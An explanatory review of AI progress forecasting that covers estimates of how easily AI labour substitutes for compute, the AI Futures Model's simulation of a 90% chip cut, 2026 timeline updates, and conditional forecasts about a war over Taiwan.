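Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 data points on spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to keep its costs down uses more of whichever input has become cheaper, and the size of this shift shows how easily one input replaces the other. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, the elasticity is 1 if the company then uses twice as much compute per employee, and 2 if it uses four times as much.

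Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and compute per employee rose even faster. The resulting elasticity of substitution, 2.58, suggests that labour and compute are easy substitutes and that research speed has no ceiling.

However, researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. These runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated a version in which the input is the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, meaning its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more of these experiments.

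The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as the input. The estimate for frontier-sized experiments rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, so once the calculation allows for training compute, only the number of staff is left to explain. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

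The estimate of 2.58 has a different weakness. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the calculation shouldn't change the elasticity, but doing so lowers it to about zero. Most of the other checks left both estimates roughly unchanged. But when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, the higher estimate fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. At equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 300 times today's speed. If the elasticity is one standard error lower, the ceiling is 14 times today's speed, and if it is one standard error higher, there is practically no ceiling. A forecaster could therefore learn very little about the ceiling even from an estimate this precise.

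### The dispute over when compute would run short

Because good data on AI research is lacking, Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* draws on evidence from other industries. One study of American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, which implies a ceiling for AI research of about five times today's speed. Epoch AI also notes that experimental compute and software efficiency have both grown three- to fourfold a year in AI, faster than in the other software fields it compared, which suggests that experiments matter. Scientists have already automated much of their programming and laboratory work, but science has not sped up dramatically. Epoch AI concludes that a software-only singularity is unlikely by default, though it admits that the evidence is poor.

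Tom Davidson answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He expects compute to become a serious constraint only after AI has sped up research a great deal.

**Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.** The factory data typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while a software-only singularity would involve changes of many orders of magnitude. Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, because companies reorganise production around the input they have plenty of. Davidson thinks fast AIs could reorganise their research in days or weeks. They could also become smarter, whereas the factory data mostly measure the effect of having more workers. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher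 were as good as the best one at their company.

These are good reasons to distrust 0.7, but they don't show that the true value is higher. Optimistic models are also hard to extrapolate. Ho and Whitfill note that the usual equation lets progress become almost instantaneous if the number of researchers rises fast enough, even though some experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of AI researchers may be limited by how well they can divide up their work and combine the results.

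Davidson finds it hard to believe that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the ceiling is below thirtyfold. He argues that they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and make every part of the training software more efficient. He therefore places the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. This argument assumes much of what is in dispute, because it derives the elasticity from a guess about the ceiling. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could defend a low ceiling. He also says that the exact elasticity within his range makes little difference in the early stages, but in the table above, the speed at 1,000 times the labour is already 10 at one end of the range and 32 at the other.

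**Better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need.** If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. But this may not help if the experiments that matter are frontier-sized, as Whitfill and Wu assume in one version of their analysis. Better algorithms also let companies train more capable models, so those experiments get more ambitious at the same rate, and the number a company can run stays the same.

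Davidson replies that researchers can learn from ever smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full run, the compute for one full run is enough for a thousand tests. He adds that the number of frontier-sized experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, answers that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than researchers had a few years ago. The decline in frontier-sized experiments therefore doesn't show that algorithms would keep improving if compute stopped growing. The central question is whether AI systems doing research would be better than people at predicting the results of a large run from a small test.

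Davidson argues that AI might improve through small experiments, better-designed experiments, new training data or better software around the model, and that a shortage of compute would have to block all of these routes to stop progress. Epoch AI's later work partly supports this, suggesting that AI researchers might make rapid progress by building better tasks and environments for training, though nobody knows how far this would go.

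The two sides are closer on probabilities than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which predicts strong compute bottlenecks, puts the chance of a similar jump in software efficiency at about 15%. Many milestones need far less than a 100,000-fold gain, so even a forecaster who thinks such a jump is unlikely should allow for AI research offsetting part of a chip shortage.

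### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

A shortage of chips limits training as well as experiments. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from making the runs larger.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together made the models 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even when they included improvements they had not tested themselves, the total gain at small scale was less than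 a hundredfold.

They then compared the LSTM, a common type of language model before 2017, with the transformer, which replaced it, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they required better performance, and they estimated 77-fold for the largest models of 2017. When extended to the compute of 2023, their reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers accounts for 352-fold of this, and a better balance between model size and training data for another 3.7-fold. All other improvements combined account for only about 2.6-fold.

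Josephson's team found a similar pattern, with larger gains from improvements that depend on scale. Three improvements that work at any scale made a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 about 3.5 times as efficient, while published estimates for the transformer range from 10 to 50 times at large scale. Multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique, seemed to offer little when researchers introduced it in 2019 because the models they tested were too small to run short of memory, but it became important as models grew.

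These findings weaken the case for a software-only singularity, because existing estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. But a company whose chip supply stops growing can still do training runs as large as its current ones. If its researchers then discover another design that works best at large scale, the company can use it in those runs and misses only the extra benefit that larger runs would have brought.

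The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also give Davidson some support. The team detected the transformer's growing advantage with models of at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than GPT-3. Researchers can therefore sometimes predict which design will do better at a large size by comparing designs at several small sizes. But the team already knew which design had won, and choosing among hundreds of untested ideas is harder. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher's observation that many improvements work in small tests but fail in large ones.

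The size of the effect at today's scale is very uncertain. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude of compute and left out the later stages of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves the matter to future work, because testing it would require frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute.

Better data may explain much of the progress instead. Epoch AI notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than algorithms that need scale. DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million on faster chips. That shows how much a company short of chips can achieve, but Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most effective techniques work best at large scale.

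### AI-led research in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing enough research for economists to estimate directly how much it speeds up its own development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or training compute. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to keep accelerating on its own, each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents were launched.

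GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index, up from 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those four points would make research 41% more productive if each point raises productivity by 9%, and 75% more productive if each raises it by 15%. By this rough calculation, progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. But the gain per point has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that progress will cross the threshold soon. They also list shortages of experimental, training and inference compute among the factors that could weaken the feedback loop.

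METR found that the speed of model improvement doubled at Anthropic, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the company's compute was growing quickly at the time and even an elasticity of 0.5 allows almost a doubling on fixed compute. The OpenAI researchers said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents, but they were describing a trade at today's mix of compute and labour. The elasticity measures how that trade would change once AI labour became abundant but chips stayed scarce.

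To test directly how much AI research depends on compute, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements each finds. They also want to test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies could afford a test at full scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper, models when AI can replace human researchers but leaves a full account of compute's role to later research.

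Forecasters who assume steady growth in chips can largely ignore this problem. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from METR, sets the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 1. The more detailed AI Futures Model, which forecasters have used to simulate a sudden cut in compute, has a median of about 0.87. METR argues that the choice of elasticity barely affects its dates, because compute and AI labour both grow quickly and the ratio between them changes only 10- to 100-fold.

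If labour and compute have equal weights, ten times as much labour per unit of compute makes research 2.9 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.87 and 3.2 times as fast with an elasticity of 1. With 100 times as much labour per unit, research is 6.8 and 10 times as fast, respectively. The gap would keep widening if chip supply stopped while AI labour kept multiplying. With a million times as much labour per unit, research would be 46 and 1,000 times as fast. The elasticity therefore matters most in a severe chip shortage, where forecasters have the least evidence about it.

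## A tenfold cut in compute in the AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Forecasters have used the model to simulate a severe chip shortage, in which a company loses 90% of its research compute. In the simulation, the company's AI improves about six times more slowly than it would have with its original chips, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

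### Milestones and inputs

The model forecasts when a leading company will reach each of five milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all the company's programmers |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace all its human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Beat the company's best researcher by twice that person's lead over the median researcher |
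| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all mental work |
| Superintelligence | Beat the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all mental work |

More effective compute makes AI better at coding and improves its "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Both skills raise research effort, which also depends on human staff and on compute for experiments. Research improves algorithms, which raises effective compute further, though each improvement is harder to find than the last.

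Compute limits how much automation can speed up research. In the model, unlimited coding labour can raise research effort at most 15-fold if nothing else changes. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, but with taste alone and the median settings, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

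Around the start of 2026, the project's forecasters estimated that experimental compute was growing about threefold a year and staff about twofold. If AI doesn't take over research first, they expect these rates to fall to about twofold and 1.5-fold by 2030. They assume, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times the experimental compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, while a hundred times the coding staff gives only two or three times. Compute therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort.

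The AI Futures Model's median date for a milestone close to Automated Coder was five years later than the *AI 2027* model's. About one of those years came from projecting slower growth in compute and staff, and another from including experimental compute, which the older model had left out.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, expected an Automated Coder in mid-2032, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 2027 and 2085. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo expected it in late 2029 and moved his median to mid-2028 a few months later (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). These later forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

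By then the group had found a new way to estimate when the milestone would arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers more productive by a factor of 2, that this factor minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The factor minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, ending in May 2028. The full model adds the effects of compute, staff and automation to this kind of extrapolation.

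These revisions did not result from new hardware forecasts. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that the projections for compute and staff had stayed the same since December, although Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, now expected more investment than the projections were based on.

The largest change followed METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of the company's use of AI. The group calculated that AI alone had made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

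They then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. Half of these reached a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because progress accelerates less steeply in those simulations. All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028.

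The February date may be unreliable because it comes from the small share of simulations that passed the filter. A model that assigned the evidence a probability below 4% may have the wrong structure as well as the wrong settings. Simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

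### Past training and future training

To simulate a sudden loss of chips, the forecasters first had to change how the model calculates effective compute. The original version multiplied all the training compute a company had used by the efficiency of its current algorithms, as Davidson's model and *GATE* also do. This works well enough while compute grows smoothly, but a sudden loss of chips affects only future training, and the company keeps the models it has already trained.

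Suppose a company has used 100 units of training compute and normally adds 50 a year. It loses 90% of its chips, so it can now add only 5. Over the next year its algorithms become twice as efficient, rising steadily from 1 to 2. There are three ways to calculate its effective compute at the end of the year:

| Method | Calculation | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cut past training compute by 90% too | (10 + 5) × 2 | 30 |
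| Keep past compute and apply the new algorithms to all of it | (100 + 5) × 2 | 210 |
| Count each unit at the efficiency when the company used it | 100 + (5 × 1.5) | 107.5 |

The first method overstates the delay because it makes the company's AI much worse overnight, as if losing chips erased its best model. The second understates the delay because it treats old training runs as if they had used newer algorithms. A better algorithm helps only when a company trains something with it, and this company can now do very little training. Without the cut, the second method would have given 300, so it makes losing 90% of the chips appear to do only moderate damage.

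The forecasters chose the third method. Without the cut, it gives 100 + (50 × 1.5) = 175, a gain of 75 units. The company gains a tenth as much, 7.5 units, with the cut. Adding this method to the main model also made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely, because each new algorithm now takes time and compute to put into use.

The third method still treats all training as one continuous run, but companies sometimes start a new model from scratch, which would take much longer with a tenth of the chips. The forecasters therefore think a real cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than they estimate.

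### Why a tenfold cut slows progress about sixfold

The comparison is between two companies that reach the same milestone and then stop adding chips. One keeps all its chips. The other loses 90% of them and cuts training, experiments and AI researchers by the same proportion. The slowdown factor, N, is how many times longer the second company takes to reach the next milestone.

Let Q be effective compute, T the training compute used each year and A the efficiency of algorithms. Then

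growth of Q = T × A ÷ Q.

The cut reduces T tenfold, so progress immediately becomes ten times slower. Its speed then partly recovers, because algorithms keep improving and each training operation achieves more. With T fixed, Q eventually grows at the same rate as A.

When the two companies' models are equally good, Q is the same for both. The second company has a tenth of the training compute but progresses only N times more slowly, so its algorithms must be 10 ÷ N times as efficient as the first company's. It has had more time to find algorithmic improvements and relies on them for more of its progress.

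For the growth of algorithms, the model uses the same kind of equation as the time-horizon forecast:

growth of A = constant × (experimental compute)^e ÷ A^b.

Here e measures how much research effort depends on compute, and b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The second company's algorithms improve more slowly for two reasons. It has a tenth of the experimental compute, which slows them by a factor of 10^e. It has also used up more of the easy ideas, which slows them by a further (10 ÷ N)^b. Together these give

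N = 10^e × (10 ÷ N)^b, and therefore N = 10^((e + b) ÷ (1 + b)).

With e = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the exponent is 1.4 ÷ 1.8 = 0.78 and N is 6.0. This value is consistent with the two effects of the cut. Losing 90% of experimental compute makes research 4 times slower. The second company's algorithms are also 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 times as efficient at the same level of ability, which makes further improvements 1.5 times harder to find. Multiplying 4 by 1.5 gives 6.

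If ideas never get harder to find, b is 0 and the slowdown is just 10^e, or 4. If they get harder extremely fast, b is very large and the slowdown approaches 10, because better algorithms can no longer make up for the lost training. These are the same limits that the forecasters found. Intermediate values give:

| | b = 0.3 | b = 0.8 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| e = 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
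| e = 0.8 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

This range is close to the simulated interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving today. If they have improved quickly relative to the research effort put into them, the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising slowly, so b is low and a cut has a smaller effect.

The value of e also changes as AI takes over research. According to the survey, ten times the compute gives 2.5 times the research effort. This implies an e of 0.4 and, if b is 0.8, a slowdown of 4.6. The simulation gives a slowdown of about 5 when the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder. Later, AI labour is abundant and compute is the main limit on research, so e is higher.

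A company could reduce the slowdown by protecting its most important use of compute or by moving to research that needs fewer experiments, but the estimate includes neither response. However, progress starts out ten times slower and takes time to recover, so the sixfold figure could understate the delay to a milestone that was already close.

### The effect of timing

How long a sixfold slowdown delays a milestone depends on how much work remains. If a milestone is six months away with the company's existing chips, it would be about three years away after the cut, with an 80% interval of 21 months to four years. The milestone would therefore probably not happen within two years, but probably would within five.

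The total delay is larger compared with a future in which the company keeps adding chips. In one run of the model with Kokotajlo's settings, the Automated Coder arrived in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. When compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, with no chips lost, the Automated Coder arrived in 2039, and superintelligence took well over five more years. When growth stopped at the start of 2029, after two more years of adding chips, the Automated Coder was only about a year late, though superintelligence still took another four years.

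A reader used the project's estimates of algorithmic progress to simulate a 90% cut in the leading company's compute, combined with an attack on the chip supply chain. In the simulation, this delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but the delay shrank to six months as the cut moved closer to the end of its training.

### METR's simpler model

METR built a version of the model with eight parameters instead of 33, partly because it considered the original too sensitive to an assumption about how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing that assumption could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model leaves out time horizons and research taste, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032.

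If f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, people work only on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as much human labour. The growth of algorithms is then

growth of A = (staff ÷ (1 − f))^α × compute^ζ ÷ A^β.

Here α and ζ measure how much labour and compute contribute to research, and β plays the same role as b above. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100% but never reaches it.

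In METR's sensitivity analysis, the forecast date depends most on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much better AI must become to automate more tasks. The relative importance of labour and compute has little effect. However, METR fixes the growth of compute in advance, at 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and gradually slowing afterwards, so the analysis doesn't show how a chip shortage would affect the date.

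At the midpoints of METR's ranges, α is about 0.21, ζ is 0.69 and β is 0.65. With no further automation, algorithms would eventually improve at a steady rate of about 3.4-fold a year, and compute would account for over 80% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If compute stopped growing, the rate would gradually fall to about 1.25-fold a year. Automation would offset only part of this loss, since with compute and algorithms fixed, even automating 99% of research tasks makes research 2.6 times as fast as automating none.

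Putting the midpoints of METR's parameter ranges into the formula for a tenfold cut gives a 6.5-fold slowdown, and the extremes of the ranges give 4.3 and 8.7. This only weakly confirms the sixfold estimate, because METR took its parameters partly from other forecasting models.

### Pausing one activity

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the AI Futures Model slightly understates the effect.

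The effect is small because Anthropic keeps its chips and its researchers can still run experiments, improve algorithms and use existing models during the six weeks. This work makes pretraining more productive when it starts.

Under the equation for effective compute, a company makes up most of the time it loses by pausing training. Suppose a company has 100 units of effective compute and would normally have 130 after six weeks and 1,000 after a year. If it stops all training for those six weeks while its algorithms keep improving, it still has 100 units, which is 30 short. Once training resumes at the normal rate, it stays 30 units short, so it ends the year with 970 units instead of 1,000 and is about five days behind. Anthropic delayed only pretraining, so a smaller effect is plausible.

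A company that lost 90% of its chips would add only 90 units over the year instead of 900. It would finish with 190 and be nearly nine months behind, even if its algorithms improved as fast as before. Its algorithms would actually improve more slowly, because it could no longer run most of its experiments, and it would fall further behind every month until it replaced the chips.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a delay can put a company behind its competitors for a while and still barely change when powerful AI arrives.

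A repeated restriction on research causes a longer delay than a single pause in training. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if it kept doing this, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Using the same model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays can exceed a single waiting period because every new generation of models has to wait. They are still far shorter than the delays from losing most of a company's chips, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly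 worse.

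## Forecasts conditional on losing Taiwan's chip production

An invasion or blockade of Taiwan could cut nearly every AI developer off from new chips at once. To account for this risk, a forecaster needs to estimate the chance of a war and the chance of reaching a milestone if there is one. Several markets and panels have estimated the first, but hardly anyone has estimated the second. An estimate of the second is also easy to misread, because fast AI progress may itself make a war more likely.

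### How likely forecasters think a war is

TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026) and dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026) report prices from Polymarket, where traders bet real money. Manifold runs similar markets with play money. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives the consensus of a forecasting panel. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected older forecasts for their paper on transformative AGI by 2043.

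| Forecast | Event | Probability | Implied risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, May 2026 | Invasion in 2026 | 7% | 11% |
| Polymarket, June 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 15.5% | 10% |
| Manifold, April 2026 | Full-scale invasion before 2030 | 35% | 11% |
| RAND panel, December 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island within six months | 1% | 2% |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | Invasion by 2030 | 29% | 5% |
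| Metaculus, May 2023 | Blockade by 2030 | 35% | 6% |
| Six superforecasters, July 2021 | Conflict with over 100 deaths within five years | 14% | 3% |

The last column gives the annual risk, assuming it stays constant over the period. The three market prices imply 10% to 11%. The forecasts from the RAND panel and the superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) imply 2% to 3%, even though their questions cover more than a full invasion.

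Interest rates may explain part of the gap. Someone who bets against an invasion on Polymarket ties up 84.5 cents until the end of 2027 to win 15.5 cents. If these traders want a return of 5% a year, a price of 15.5% means they think the chance of an invasion by then is only about 9%, or 6% a year. The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?* (2026) quotes the latest threat assessment by America's intelligence agencies, which says that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027. It also reports a concern that the agencies might have political reasons to play down the threat.

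The disagreement over the chance of war matters for AI forecasts. If a war would make a milestone 20 percentage points less likely, a 35% chance of war lowers the forecast by seven points and a 10% chance lowers it by two.

### What a war would cut off

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) says that Taiwan produces virtually all of the leading AI chips. In 2025, TSMC's factory in Arizona began making 4-nanometre chips but still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

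Production could stop even if no missile hit a factory. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that chip plants need imported gases, spare parts and foreign technicians, and that suppliers could remotely disable the software in the plants' tools. Taiwanese engineers might refuse to work, and either side might sabotage the plants to keep them from the other. After a peaceful takeover, China could keep the chips for itself. A blockade would also stop many of the imports the plants need.

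Chips already in data centres outside Taiwan would keep running. Companies sold roughly 13 million of the existing 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the total will reach about 53 million at the end of 2026, 137 million a year later and 345 million at the end of 2028. If all production stopped at the end of 2026, then after one year developers would have 39% of the compute they had expected, and after two years 15%. Few chips would wear out in that time, because most would be less than two years old when production stopped. A halt in production would therefore be closer to the AI Futures Model's simulation in which compute stops growing than to its simulation of a sudden tenfold cut.

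Estimates of how long the shortage would last differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report's figure of 20 months for other companies to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which world microprocessor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The two figures measure different things, since a company could match TSMC's technology within 20 months and still need many more years to build as many factories, train engineers to run them and reduce the share of defective chips.

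The most likely substitutes are Samsung, Intel and TSMC's own plants abroad. One reader of the 2043 paper thought it overrated TSMC, since Samsung was only about one generation behind and Intel perhaps two, and Nvidia had recently used Samsung for its leading graphics chips. The reply was that losing TSMC would delay AGI by a few years but not prevent it. Nvidia would have to bid for capacity in Samsung's factories, Samsung would have to get out of existing contracts, and engineers from both companies would have to adapt the designs and fix early defects. New factories would then have to replace TSMC's volume.

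In 2023 it also seemed doubtful that Nvidia could outbid Apple for the chip production capacity that would remain without Taiwan. AI companies now outbid phone makers, but they need far more chips than they did then, so Samsung and Intel would have to replace a much larger supply.

### The war step in the 2043 estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based the 70% for their war step on a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war delays AGI past the deadline:

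1 − (0.40 × 0.75) = 70%.

They based the 40% mainly on other people's forecasts. Superforecasters gave a 14% chance of a conflict over Taiwan within five years, which becomes 36% when extended to fifteen years. The pair leaned towards lower figures, 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war, but raised the total to 40% because they expected progress towards AGI to provoke attacks. This adjustment adds three points if the two wars are independent, since 30% and 10% then combine to 37%. It adds ten points if a global war would happen only as part of a war over Taiwan, since the combined chance is then 30%.

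The 75% depends heavily on when AGI would arrive without a war. The pair expected it so close to the deadline that even a short delay would matter. In the later discussion, a delay of a few years had perhaps a 50–50 chance of pushing AGI past 2043. Using 50% for every severe war raises the estimated chance that war doesn't derail AGI from 70% to 80%, and the overall forecast from 0.40% to 0.46%. The paper advises readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimate of the derailment risk substantially, since there would be less time for a war to come first.

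Ngo objects that a world with many more chip factories would depend less on Taiwan. The strength of this objection also varies with the date. It is strong for 2043, because companies will have had nearly two decades to build factories elsewhere, but weak for a milestone expected before 2030 if Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right about how long American dependence on Taiwan will last.

### How conditional questions work

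A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Metaculus usually asks these questions in pairs, with one forecast for "if yes" and another for "if no". Once forecasters know whether the condition was met, Metaculus scores the forecast for that outcome and voids the other.

Conditional markets refund traders if the condition isn't met. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of a market on whether the pseudonymous blogger will come out against the sweetener aspartame, on condition that the blogger first reveals their identity. A trader buys a contract for 12 cents. If the blogger stays anonymous, the trader gets the 12 cents back. If the blogger reveals their identity, the contract pays $1 if they then oppose aspartame and nothing if they don't.

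Let c be the chance that the condition comes true, q the chance of the outcome if it does, and p the price. The trader's expected profit is

c × (q − p).

The profit is zero when p equals q, so the price should settle at the conditional probability, however unlikely the condition is. But traders have little reason to correct a wrong price when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and a trader is sure it is worth 30. Without a condition, the expected profit is 10 cents, or 50%. With a condition that has a 10% chance of being met, the expected profit is one cent, or 5%, and the money may be tied up for years, so a savings account could pay more.

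### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) studied how to find conditional questions worth asking, in work for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and then for earlier events that had at least a 10% chance and would change that estimate a lot. Interviews usually followed one path through three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, with stronger warning signs at each later date.

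The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information", which is how much learning the answer would change a forecaster's mind on average. A question scores low if the event would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen.

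Thirteen of the questions from the interviews were compared with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

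The best question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments responding ineffectively, would resolve about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction. A question about revenue from deep learning would resolve 1.7%, and a question from a forecasting platform about restrictions on compute would resolve 0.13%. These scores come from eight people who made unusually hard forecasts very quickly. They also concern extinction, so the question about compute restrictions might well be more informative about when AI reaches a milestone.

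Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the indicators to the public, each paired with the extinction question. Nobody has published a tree of this kind for AI milestone dates and Taiwan, though the method would suit the subject. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in a tree to be causal. That is harmless for finding good warning signs, but it is a serious problem for estimating what a war would do.

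### When war and fast AI share a cause

Suppose AI progress will turn out to be either fast or slow, with equal probability. Rapid American progress alarms China, so war has a 30% chance in the fast world and a 10% chance in the slow one. The milestone then has these invented probabilities:

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 80% | 20% |
| War | 60% | 10% |

War lowers the chance of the milestone by 20 points in the fast world and 10 in the slow one, or 15 on average. A forecaster who has to say how likely the milestone is "if there is a war" must also consider what a war would reveal about AI. The overall chance of war is 20%, of which the fast world contributes 15 points, so a war makes it 75% likely that progress is fast. Then

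P(milestone given war) = (0.75 × 0.60) + (0.25 × 0.10) = 47.5%.

Peace makes a fast world slightly less likely than before, at 43.75%, so

P(milestone given peace) = (0.4375 × 0.80) + (0.5625 × 0.20) ≈ 46%.

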